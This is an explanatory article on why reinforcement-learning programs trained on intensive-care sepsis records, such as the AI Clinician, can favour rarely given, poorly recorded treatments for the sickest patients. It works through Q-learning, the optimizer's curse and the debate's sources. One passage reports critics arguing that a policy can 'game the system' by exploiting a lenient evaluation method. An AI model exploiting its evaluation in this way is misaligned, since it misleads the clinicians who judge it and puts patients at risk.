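# Why Q-learning can recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients

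## How does a program learn treatment rules from hospital records?

Q-learning is a method for working out which action to take in each situation to get the best long-run outcome. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. Since about 2017, researchers have applied it and closely related methods to old intensive-care records, hoping to find treatment rules that would keep more patients alive than current practice does. The programs score each treatment by the outcomes that followed it and recommend the one with the highest score. In a debate mostly about sepsis, critics object that this can fail badly for the sickest patients. Many of them die whatever their doctors do, so the usual treatments score poorly, and a treatment that hardly anyone received can get the highest score by luck.

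### Sepsis and its treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues and organs. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016), a report by a task force of specialists, gives the current definition and puts hospital mortality above 10% for patients who meet the criteria. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, blood pressure stays low even after the patient has had enough fluid, and mortality exceeds 40%.

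Mean arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries over a whole heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). If it drops too far, blood no longer reaches the tissues properly. *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock* (Wieruszewski and Jozwiak, 2026) lists the risks as irreversible organ injury, complete cardiovascular collapse and death. Doctors raise the pressure mainly with intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, and vasopressors, which narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs, while a high vasopressor dose can strain the heart and deprive the fingers or the gut of blood.

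The main international guideline, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), recommends a starting target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure in septic shock, or 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or older. For patients whose pressure has fallen, it suggests giving fluids first and then vasopressors if the pressure stays low, starting with norepinephrine. The panel rated the evidence for that order as very low in certainty. If a patient still has poor blood flow after the first 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram, the guideline accepts either a generous or a sparing approach to further fluid. Practice also varies. For *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026) interviewed 18 consultants, 12 of whom named 65 as their standard target. This leaves room for a better rule, which is what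 attracted machine-learning researchers.

Researchers also needed a measure of how ill a patient is, and they mostly use the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). It grades six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each, for a total between 0 and 24. The circulation points depend partly on treatment. Under the scoring table in *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019), a patient on more than 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute gets the full 4 points because of the dose. A high score therefore partly reflects what doctors had already decided to do. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) revised the score with new thresholds and newer forms of organ support, but the early sepsis studies used the original.

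### States, actions and Q-values

To turn hospital records into a reinforcement learning problem, researchers divide each patient's stay into time steps and define a few terms. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains them using sepsis as the example. The state is a summary of the patient's condition at one time step, including data such as vital signs, laboratory results and age. The action is the treatment choice at that step. The reward is a number the designers assign to what happens next. In the sepsis studies discussed here, it is usually zero until the end of the record, then positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

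A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Clinicians have no such rule written down, so researchers count how often clinicians chose each action in each state and use those frequencies as the clinicians' policy, called the behaviour policy.

The program learns from whether the patient survives, not from hourly blood pressure readings, because short-term goals such as a particular blood pressure may not track survival very closely, according to Gottesman and colleagues. It therefore has to judge a dozen or more decisions from one number at the end. If a patient died after 15 time steps, one of the 15 treatments may have been bad, or all of them may have been sensible and the patient's prognosis hopeless.

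The program uses Q-values to spread that final number back over the decisions. A Q-value is the estimated long-run outcome of taking an action in a state and following a given policy afterwards. Suppose survival scores +100 and death −100, and 80 of every 100 patients survive after a certain action in a certain state. Ignoring a small correction for delay, the Q-value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. A Q-value of 0 means that half the patients survive, and −60 means that four in five die.

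Q-learning fills in these values by going through the records one step at a time and applying a single update:

Q(s,a) ← r + γ max Q(s',a')

Here s is the patient's state, a is the action the doctors took, r is the immediate reward, and s' is the patient's state at the next time step. The symbol a' stands for any action available in s', and "max" picks the highest Q-value among those actions. The arrow means that the number on the right replaces the one on the left. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less. When γ is 0.99, a reward 18 steps away counts for about 83% as much as an immediate one.

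In practice the program moves only part of the way towards the new number at each update, because a single patient's next state is partly a matter of chance. The version in Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, includes a learning rate α (alpha) for this:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s',a')]

In an invented example, a patient is in a state at 4 pm where the action her doctors chose has a Q-value of 40. By 8 pm she has moved to a new state, still alive and in intensive care, so r is 0. The best action in the new state has a Q-value of 60. The number on the right of the first formula is therefore 0 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, and with α at 0.1 the 4 pm value rises from 40 to 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 59.4 = 41.94. The values settle after many passes through many patients' records.

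Now suppose that at 8 pm her doctors chose an action worth 20 instead of the one worth 60. The update still uses 60, because Q-learning assumes the highest-valued action at every later step, whatever the doctors actually did. This is how the method can find a better policy than the one that produced the records. But if the 60 is too high, the error also raises the value of the 4 pm action, and then of the actions before it.

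### Policy iteration

Policy iteration, another way to find a best policy, starts with a model of how patients move between states. For each state and action, the researchers count where patients went next and turn the counts into probabilities. If an action was taken 40 times in a state, and the patient was in state 212 four hours later in 10 of those cases, the estimated chance of moving to state 212 is 25%.

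Once the program has the model, it no longer needs the records. It starts with an arbitrary policy and uses the estimated probabilities to calculate how well patients in each state would do under it. Then it changes the policy to choose the action with the highest calculated value in each state. It recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats the process until no change brings any improvement.

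Q-learning works directly from the recorded steps, while policy iteration works from a table of probabilities estimated from those steps. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that when Q-learning repeatedly draws on a fixed batch of records, it converges to the optimal values of the model built by counting transitions in that batch, which is the kind of model policy iteration uses. If an action has no records in a state, its Q-value stays at the starting value the programmer chose. The proof covers Q-values kept in a table. Many later systems use a neural network, which also estimates values for combinations of state and action that are missing from the records, and this introduces additional errors.

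Both methods end by picking the action with the highest estimate in each state. In their plain form, neither accounts for how many patients an estimate is based on, though estimates for rare actions are much noisier than those for common ones.

### Why fixed records are different from trial and error

Reinforcement learning was developed mainly for programs that can act. A program learning a video game plays it, adjusts its values based on the score, and plays again. If it greatly overrates a move, it will make that move, because it picks whichever looks best, and the poor result will lower its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that slight overestimation can even help in this setting, because it leads the program to try actions it knows little about.

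In intensive care, a program can't learn by trying treatments on patients to see what happens. Gottesman and colleagues write that researchers do not want to experiment with patients' lives without evidence that the new strategy may be better than current practice. The program therefore has to learn from a fixed set of records, which is called offline reinforcement learning. If it overrates a treatment, no new patient receives that treatment, so no new outcome can correct the estimate. Because the program still picks the treatment with the highest estimate, it will tend to choose treatments it has overrated.

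In an experiment with a simulated one-legged robot, Fujimoto and colleagues showed how much worse a program can perform without feedback. One program controlled the robot for a million time steps and learned as it went. A second program used the same learning algorithm on the same data, but did not control the robot while the data came in. The second program did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. In another test, the second program learned only from an expert's records, and it soon began to select actions that the expert had never taken.

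These were neural networks choosing among a continuous range of movements, and some of their problems came from estimating the value of actions missing from the data. A table of a few hundred patient states does not make such estimates, so the size of the effect does not carry over to the sepsis work, but the lack of correction does. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) raises the same concern, describing learning by maximising value as a process that "drifts toward treatments the records cannot verify".

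### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, October 2018), presented the AI Clinician, the system at the centre of the debate. Raghu and others had published an earlier attempt in 2017, from which Gottesman and colleagues took their four-hour steps, but later work starts from the AI Clinician.

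The program learned from MIMIC-III, a free database from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The database covers 38,597 adult patients in critical care between 2001 and 2012, with an average of 4,579 charted observations per hospital admission (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). Staff recorded these observations during ordinary care, and nobody assigned treatments at random. Dates of death outside the hospital come from Social Security records, which makes it possible to use survival at 90 days as the outcome.

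Komorowski and colleagues selected 17,083 admissions with sepsis. In 18.9% of them, the patient died within 90 days. They left out patients whose doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because those decisions no longer aimed at survival. For each remaining patient, they took up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis and divided it into four-hour steps, each with 48 variables.

| Element | Choice in the AI Clinician |
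|---|---|
| State | One of 750 clusters of similar patient measurements, plus two end states for death and discharge |
| Action | One of 25 combinations: five levels of total fluid and five levels of maximum vasopressor dose over four hours |
| Reward | +100 for survival at 90 days, −100 for death |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |
| Method | Policy iteration on transition counts |

The clusters came from k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into a chosen number of groups of similar points. Two patients in the same cluster count as being in the same state, even if one has lung cancer and the other is recovering from heart surgery. For each drug, the lowest of the five levels is zero, and the other four are quartiles of the doses doctors actually gave. The top fluid level starts at 530 millilitres in four hours and the top vasopressor level at 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute, with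 no upper limit on either.

This leaves little data for each pair of state and action. With 750 states and 25 actions, there are 18,750 possible pairs. The researchers trained each model on 80% of the admissions, about 13,700, and a 72-hour window holds 18 steps, so the training data contain at most about 246,000 decisions. That is an average of at most about 13 per pair, and some pairs had fewer because doctors did not spread their choices evenly.

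Komorowski and colleagues knew that sparse data could be dangerous, so they limited the program to treatments that doctors had used with some frequency. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020), which rebuilt the system from its published code, describes the rule more clearly. If doctors had taken an action fewer than five times in a state, the program could not recommend it there. An action below such a threshold is called unsupported. If every action in a state was unsupported, the policy defaulted to no treatment. Five is a low threshold, and the program compares an action with six or seven records on equal terms with one that has hundreds.

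The team repeated the procedure with 500 different clusterings and kept the policy with the highest lower-bound estimate of value on the fifth of admissions held back from training. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, using death in hospital as the outcome because 90-day survival was not available. They reported that the policy's choices had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' and that mortality was lowest where the doses patients had received matched the recommended ones. All of these results came from records of doctors' own decisions, and no patient was treated on the program's advice.

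Researchers still use much of this set-up. *medR* (2026) applies the same grid of 25 actions to 7,501 patients in MIMIC-IV, the successor database, and *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses it on MIMIC-III. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) follows the 2018 data preparation and keeps the four-hour steps, but lets doses vary continuously. However, two papers on "MIMIC-III sepsis" may study rather different patients. Ji and colleagues ran the published code and got 20,090 admissions, while the original paper had 17,083. In the quantile regression paper, under 10% of the 19,611 patients are counted as non-survivors, about half the 90-day death rate in the 2018 study.

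## What has been claimed, and by whom?

In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) make the common criticism that Q-learning may learn to recommend dangerous treatments for severely ill patients. They write that this can happen because the actions clinicians choose most often have "consistently low rewards", while rarer actions may have "high but noisy estimated values". An estimate is noisy when it rests on so few patients that chance can change it greatly.

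The sentence comes from their summary of earlier research. They did not test it in their own experiment, which examined whether treatment data help to predict how a patient's illness develops. They credit the idea to a critique of the AI Clinician that researchers at Emory University and Georgia Tech posted in February 2019. That critique warns of dangerous recommendations for very sick patients, but it gives other reasons and does not discuss noisy estimates of rare actions. The difference matters in practice because collecting more records would reduce noise but would not remove the errors the 2019 critics had in mind.

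### What the 2019 critique argued

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, started from an odd result in the original study, where a policy of giving no drugs usually had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. They rebuilt the system on a sicker group of patients and presented one patient for whom their version recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure. Their explanation covers both how the policy is learned and how it is evaluated.

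Very sick patients receive fluids and vasopressors, and many of them die. A program trained only on which outcomes followed which treatments can associate these treatments with death, and then avoid recommending them even where they were the right choice. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. It can affect common treatments as well as rare ones. If doctors gave a treatment to thousands of patients, but always to the sickest, its estimated value could be very precise and still far too low.

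The method used to estimate the value of the AI Clinician's policy from old records gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. If a patient dies after full treatment and the AI Clinician would have recommended something else, the death counts against the clinicians' policy but hardly at all against the AI Clinician's. Jeter and colleagues conclude that the program can "game the system" by acting differently from clinicians in difficult cases.

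However, they conflate the two parts when they write that the program learns to avoid treatment because of the evaluation method. Policy iteration works from the table of transition counts and does not use the evaluation weights. The AI Clinician's developers used those weights afterwards, to choose among 500 finished policies. A lenient evaluation could therefore have favoured a policy that withheld treatment, or failed to detect one, but it could not have caused any of the 500 to withhold treatment. The link between treatment and death could have caused this, because it is already in the counts.

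Jeter and colleagues also feared that a program trained on four-hour summaries of patient data might make the opposite mistake and learn to give vasopressors to patients who do not need them. Within four hours, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and a vasopressor can restore it, so the summary can show a normal pressure alongside a vasopressor dose. Rewarding the program only for survival, and not for adequate blood pressure, would do nothing to correct this.

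They come closest to discussing rarity when they remark that the model all but ignores infrequent events, such as a patient's sudden deterioration. They think it gives too little weight to rare events in the course of an illness, whereas Park and colleagues describe rare treatments whose estimated values may be too high.

### The developers' reply

The AI Clinician's developers answered within weeks. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), they argued that a program biased towards no treatment would mostly recommend no treatment. On average, theirs recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than clinicians gave. They also said they had limited the program to decisions clinicians made relatively often, so that it could not pick actions almost nobody had tried.

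Averages do not show whether a policy treats the sickest patients safely, because it can raise vasopressor doses for thousands of moderately ill patients and still withhold them from a small group with very high SOFA scores. The five-record limit on rare actions was also loose. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that this first model could have learned some wrong decisions and said it was not ready for clinical use.

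### How the attribution shifted

Two of the 2024 paper's three authors had described the critique accurately a year earlier, in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023). *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* cites the critique for possible bias in how the evaluation weights patients' outcomes, and does not mention rare actions in that connection. It also correctly states that the AI Clinician used policy iteration, as Jeter and colleagues had done, whereas the 2024 paper calls the method "tabular *Q*-learning".

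Park and colleagues write that critics have faulted these policies for incorrect and even dangerous treatment plans, particularly for more severely ill patients, and they cite both the critique and the 2023 study. The study offers limited support for that criticism. In it, 24 intensive-care clinicians decided on treatment for four patients, and for three of those patients they saw a recommendation from a retrained AI Clinician. Some clinicians rejected its advice outright, and one lost faith in it when it proposed a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure the clinician did not consider low. But the researchers had deliberately picked cases where the program departed from common practice, and they write that nobody could know whether its advice was better or worse. Four cases are also too few to show whether the advice gets worse as patients get sicker.

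### Does it matter which method the system used?

The mix-up between the two methods is understandable, because the developers did use an update much like Q-learning's, though only to estimate the value of what clinicians had done. It also does little to weaken the claim, since either method can give an action a near-perfect score based on only six patients. Suppose six patients in a certain state received an unusual dose as their last recorded treatment, and all six survived. Policy iteration turns those counts into a 100% chance of survival, while Q-learning moves the Q-value towards +100 as it repeatedly processes the same six records.

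The agreement between the two methods is a simple case of the result by Fujimoto and colleagues described earlier. An error caused by small counts therefore affects both methods when the values are stored in a table.

The methods can differ when a state has no records of an action, because a Q-learning table then keeps that action's starting value. If the starting value is 0 and only 30% of patients in the state survive the usual treatments, those treatments have values near −40, so the untried action ranks highest. The AI Clinician's threshold prevented this.

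### An earlier and closer source

A better source for the claim is a May 2018 paper by Gottesman and colleagues, which appeared before the AI Clinician. Three of the AI Clinician's five developers were co-authors. The researchers applied a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to sepsis records from MIMIC-III. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which the researchers said made little clinical sense.

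They explain that most severely ill patients receive aggressive treatment and many of them die, so aggressive treatment has a poor record. The data contained no comparable patients who went untreated, and therefore no deaths linked to doing little. An option that doctors rarely or never chose could then look better than treatments known to have poor outcomes.

The 2018 explanation contains most of what Park and colleagues later wrote: the severely ill patients, the low scores of common treatments and the tendency to recommend unusual ones. However, it does not include noise in the same sense. A treatment that only a handful of patients received can get a high value because those patients happened to survive, whereas the high value of a treatment that nobody received must have another source, such as a starting value or a neural network's estimate. The 2018 explanation covers both cases without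 distinguishing between them.

The paper also does not report how high a SOFA score had to be, how many patients were involved, what doses the policies recommended or how many records supported those doses. It presents the observation in one paragraph, to illustrate why evaluation needs care. The observation is credible as a report from people who had worked closely with these data, but nobody can check its size or reproduce it from the description.

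Ji and colleagues cite the 2019 critique for the high estimated value of giving no drugs, and the 2018 paper for policies that prefer less intensive, rarely observed treatments in very sick patients. Park and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues but not the 2018 paper, so they may have merged these two arguments from the same small literature.

More recent papers state the problem in general terms. *DeepEN* (2025), on tube feeding in critical care, states that always taking the highest Q-value leads to overestimates when the values are noisy or poorly supported, and that these errors can lead to unsafe recommendations. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, also links poorly covered actions to inflated values. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) says that a program trained on a closed dataset treats unknown actions as the best ones. These statements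 apply to patients at any level of severity, so they support the statistical half of the claim but leave open whether the sickest patients fare worst.

### Four claims in one

The sentence in the 2024 paper combines four claims, and each could be true or false independently of at least some of the others:

1. In severe states, the actions clinicians usually choose have low Q-values.
2. The Q-values of rare actions are noisy.
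3. The program often recommends rare actions because some of those noisy values come out too high.
4. Following the recommendations would harm patients.

**Common actions score low.** A Q-value estimates future reward, so if most patients in a state die, the actions most of them received will have negative values, as the 2018 paper describes. Confounding can push the values lower still. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of severely ill patients who receive fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse. An analysis that does not account for how sick they were will associate early fluids with bad outcomes. However, for a patient who is very likely to die whatever doctors do, a low value would be accurate for every action, including the rare ones.

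**Rare actions have noisy scores.** This is ordinary statistics, and none of these authors disputes it. The 2018 paper adds that algorithms can underestimate the value of rarely performed actions as well as overestimate it. Noise alone therefore does not favour rare actions, but it becomes a problem when a program picks the highest of many estimates.

**The program picks rare actions.** The best clinical support for this claim comes from Ji and colleagues, who found that their rebuilt AI Clinician often recommended actions with few records behind them. In the case they examined most closely, the recommended action had only six records in that patient state, and all six patients had survived. But patients in that state had mostly normal measurements, so the example supports the small-sample mechanism without connecting it to severe illness. The 2018 observation is about severe illness but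 includes no counts. Neither paper reports how often the program chose rare actions in severe states compared with milder ones.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that the result is harmful, because a rare treatment isn't necessarily a bad one. It may be dangerous, but it may also suit an unusual patient or be a sound idea that few doctors have adopted. The review *Beyond Prediction* warns that deleting rare actions from the data may remove valuable treatments.

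Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, studied ICU-Sepsis, a simulated intensive care unit that other researchers had built from the MIMIC-III patient records. An action counts as unsupported if it has 20 or fewer records in a state, and the simulation's results depend on what is assumed to happen after such actions. Choosing treatments at random keeps 78% of simulated patients alive if unsupported actions work about as well as the average well-recorded action in the same state, but only about 1% if they always lead to death. The records cannot determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

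Unsupported actions are also part of normal care. Under the benchmark's version of the clinicians' policy, a simulated patient has a 48% chance of receiving at least one. Alif and colleagues can therefore infer from an action's rarity that its effect is uncertain, but they would need separate evidence to show that it is dangerous, such as a clinician's review of the case or knowledge of what the drug does.

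### Too little treatment or too much

A dangerous recommendation can be for too little treatment or too much. The minimal treatment that Gottesman and colleagues observed in 2018 would leave very sick patients without support for their blood pressure, and Jeter and colleagues predict the same failure in their main argument. Ji and colleagues found overtreatment when they reviewed the case of a patient who was recovering well from heart surgery. The policy recommended restarting large doses of fluid and vasopressor, which they judged would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. Jeter and colleagues also worry about overtreatment, in the form of vasopressors for patients with normal blood pressure.

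A preference for rare actions could lead a program to undertreat the sickest patients and overtreat stable ones, because which actions are rare depends on the patient's state. Doctors treat most patients with very high SOFA scores aggressively, so the rare choice is often to do little. Stable patients usually get little or no treatment, so the rare choice is a high dose. This is only a tendency, since an extreme dose can be rare in a severe state too. Still, a program's average dose is a poor guide to its safety, because excessive doses for stable patients can hide missing treatment for the sickest.

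## Why would a program prefer a treatment that was hardly ever given?

Elementary statistics can be used to calculate how often a rare treatment would get the highest score by luck. The calculations below use invented patients and assume that everyone in a given state is equally ill, whichever treatment they received. Luck is then the only source of error, so the results show how much of the problem luck alone can explain.

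### The noise in a survival rate

Suppose that every patient who receives a certain treatment in a certain state has the same probability p of surviving, and that one patient's outcome does not affect another's. If n patients received the treatment, their survival rate will differ somewhat from p. The typical size of the difference is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p(1 − p) is the variance of a single outcome, scored 1 for survival and 0 for death. Averaging n outcomes divides the variance by n, and taking the square root puts the result in the same units as the survival rate.

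For a treatment with 40% survival and 400 records, the standard error of the survival estimate is √(0.4 × 0.6/400), or about 2.4 percentage points. For a treatment with 30% survival and 5 records, it is √(0.3 × 0.7/5), or about 20 points. With an error that large, a real difference between two doses would have to be very large to be detectable. Because the number of records is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many records. The rare treatment would need about 350 records to match the precision of the common one.

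Hospital records can be noisier than the formula implies, because a patient who stays in the same state on the same dose for several time steps adds a record at each step but survives or dies only once. Five records may therefore come from two or three patients.

### The highest of several estimates

Observed survival rates are right on average, because luck is roughly as likely to make them too low as too high. But when a program picks the highest of several rates, the one it picks tends to be too high. If ten treatments are equally good and have equally many records, their observed survival rates will scatter around the same true value, and the highest will belong to whichever treatment happened to have the luckiest patients.

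The excess depends on the number of treatments. The figures below assume that the errors are independent, follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and have the same standard error.

| Equally good treatments | Average excess of the highest estimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 1.97 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If ten treatments each have a true survival rate of 30% and five records, the best-looking treatment's observed survival would exceed the true rate by an average of 1.54 × 20.5, or about 32 percentage points. Its observed survival would therefore average about 62%, twice the true rate.

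More complicated treatments give the program more options to choose from. *DeepEN* combined levels of calories, protein and water, and found 51 of the 64 possible combinations in its records. It notes that many of those 51 have few records in any given state.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their examples, including the table's figures for up to ten options, and gives a short proof:

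1. Call the option with the highest estimate A, and the option that is truly best B. They may be the same.
2. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, because the program chose A.
3. B's estimate equals B's true value on average, because the estimates are unbiased.
4. B's true value is at least as high as A's, because B is truly best.
5. So on average, A's estimate is at least as high as the true value of the option chosen.

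The proof assumes only that the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each would be right on average if nobody selected among them. It does not require normal errors, independence or equal numbers of records, although these affect the size of the excess.

The excess is smaller when options share errors. Ben-Haim reproduces an example with two equally good options, each equally likely to look too good or too bad by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one option looks too good 75% of the time. If both options have the same error, this falls to 50% and the average excess disappears. Treatments in the same state can also share errors, for instance when they lead to the same next states. A shared error raises all their scores together and doesn't change their ranking. But chance outcomes among the few patients who received a rare dose affect only that dose's score.

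Real differences between the options also reduce the excess, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* replaced figures that a simulation error had made too small. For three options whose true values are evenly spaced one standard error apart, the average excess is 0.54 standard errors (the original paper had 0.22), and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. When the gaps are only a fifth of a standard error, the average excess is 0.84 standard errors and the best option has the highest estimate 42% of the time, not much better than picking at random. With five records per treatment, a fifth of a standard error is about 4 percentage points of survival, which would be a substantial benefit in medicine, but five records are far too few to detect it.

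Systematic errors can cause the same problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to improve their chances of finding work. In the simulation, no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard method, which uses a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under other assignments, still estimated gains of around 60%. They also proved that large false gains can appear even when the model is accurate on new data from the same source and researchers evaluate the policy on a separate sample. Their examples violate the assumption that the estimates are unbiased, because the model's errors are systematic.

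### When some estimates are noisier than others

The optimizer's curse makes the chosen option look better than it is, but that option may still be the best one available, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains. If ten treatments have the same number of records and nothing else is known about them, the one with the highest survival rate is still the most sensible choice, though its patients will do worse than the estimate suggests.

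When treatments have different numbers of records, the program can choose the wrong one. A comment on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50 and contains exactly 50 coins. The other nine contain 45 coins each, but their labels include random errors of up to 20 coins in either direction. When the commenter generated the nine labels, five were above 50, and the highest was 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

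In a given patient state, the program's score for the usual treatment is fairly accurate because it is based on many patients. Scores for rare treatments are based on few patients, so they can be far too high or too low by chance. About as many are too low as too high, but the program recommends the treatment with the highest score. The low scores therefore have little effect, and a rare treatment whose score is too high can be recommended over the usual one.

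*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal version of this failure. Its illustration has one state and one decision. The best action always gives a reward of 1/2, while each of the many others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Nearly all the records are of the best action. If a poor action was recorded only once and happened to give a reward of 1, its observed average is 1, and a program that picks the highest average will choose it over the best action. With ten poor actions recorded once each, the chance that at least one has a higher observed average than the best action is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%.

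The theorem applies when there are at least 500 records and the best action is expected to make up at least 91% of them. For any loss below 0.3, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, there is a problem in which choosing the action with the highest observed average reward loses at least that much on average. More records do not help, because the number of actions in the proof is the cube of the number of records. With 500 records, there are 125 million actions, so almost every poor action in the records appears only once.

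A sepsis program with 25 actions is very different from the problem in the theorem. If each action kept receiving a fixed share of the records, its estimate would become more precise as records accumulated, and the failure would fade. The theorem does show that a program can be unsafe even when the best treatment is well recorded, because the danger comes from the poorly recorded alternatives. In the theorem's problem, copying the most common action would almost always be right.

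Guarantees for plain offline methods usually require records that cover all the actions. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews the assumptions researchers make about coverage. The strongest is that every combination of state and action that some policy could reach has a positive chance of appearing in the records. But that chance can be tiny, so a particular dataset may contain five examples of a combination or none. The AI Clinician averaged so few records per combination that many of its estimates must have been very noisy even if this assumption held.

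### One severe state, worked through

Suppose doctors gave the usual treatment 400 times to patients in a severe state, and 160 of those patients (40%) survived. Doctors also gave an unusual dose five times. Its true survival rate is 30%, so switching to it would cause one more death for every ten patients. But the program has only the five outcomes from which to estimate that rate.

| Survivors out of 5 | Observed survival | Probability | Result |
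|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16.8% | Usual treatment wins |
| 1 | 20% | 36.0% | Usual treatment wins |
| 2 | 40% | 30.9% | Tie |
| 3 | 60% | 13.2% | Rare dose wins |
| 4 | 80% | 2.8% | Rare dose wins |
| 5 | 100% | 0.2% | Rare dose wins |

The rare dose appears better about 16% of the time. When it does, its observed survival rate averages 64%, more than double the true rate.

The 16% figure is sensitive to small changes. If 159 patients had survived on the usual treatment instead of 160, its survival rate would be just below 40%. Two survivors out of five would then be enough for the rare dose to look better, and the chance of that happening would rise to 47%. If the number of survivors among the 400 patients also varies by chance, and the usual treatment's true survival rate is 40%, the rare dose looks better about 31% of the time.

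In practice, the program compares several rare doses at once. Suppose there are eight, each with five records, a true survival rate of 30% and independent outcomes. If we again take the usual treatment's 40% as given, the chance that at least one rare dose appears to beat it is 1 − 0.837⁸, or 76%.

If ties go to the usual treatment, the highest observed survival rate in this state averages 60%, so the recommended policy looks much better than the usual treatment, which has a 40% survival rate. But only about 32% of patients treated as the program recommends would survive.

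### How the error reaches earlier decisions

Q-learning spreads the error beyond the state in which doctors gave the rare dose, because its update uses the highest Q-value in the next state. On the scale from −100 to +100, 40% survival is worth −20 and 60% is worth +20. In the example with eight rare doses, the best available treatment is worth −20, but the highest Q-value averages +20. The program uses that +20 as the value of reaching the severe state.

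Suppose that one time step earlier, a patient's doctors can choose between two common treatments, each with hundreds of records. Treatment A leads to the severe state half the time and otherwise to a state worth 60. Treatment B always leads to a state worth 30. Ignoring the discount factor, A's true value is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 60 = 20, so B is better. But with the severe state's inflated value of 20, the program calculates A's value as 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 and recommends A.

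The program now recommends treatment A, which puts more patients into the severe state, because it predicts that a rarely given dose will save them there. Counting the records of treatment A would not reveal the problem, since there are plenty of them, and the low count appears only for the dose given at the next step.

Averaging over many next states does not solve this, because picking the highest value pushes the estimate upwards in every state, whereas ordinary noise tends to cancel out. *The optimizer's curse* describes the same problem in a decision tree where chance first determines the situation and a decision-maker then picks the option with the best estimate. The average of those best estimates overstates the value of the whole tree.

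Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how large this effect can be in Q-learning. They studied programs that estimate Q-values with a neural network or similar method instead of storing each one in a table. They assumed that the errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and +ε (epsilon). If all n actions in the next state are equally good, a single update overestimates the value by an average of

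γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

Ignoring the discount factor γ, the average overestimate is at most two thirds of ε with five actions and 92% of ε with 25. It is zero if the best action is so much higher in value than the others that the errors cannot change the ranking.

Thrun and Schwartz also calculated when these errors would prevent Q-learning from finding the best policy. They assumed that an action always has the same result in a given state and that the only reward is 1, for reaching a goal. If the goal is 20 steps away and there are 20 actions, they expect learning to fail once ε exceeds about 0.022, or 2.2% of the reward. This threshold does not apply directly to sepsis, where a treatment's result is uncertain and death has its own negative reward, but it shows that in an unfavourable case, small errors can make Q-learning fail over a long chain of decisions.

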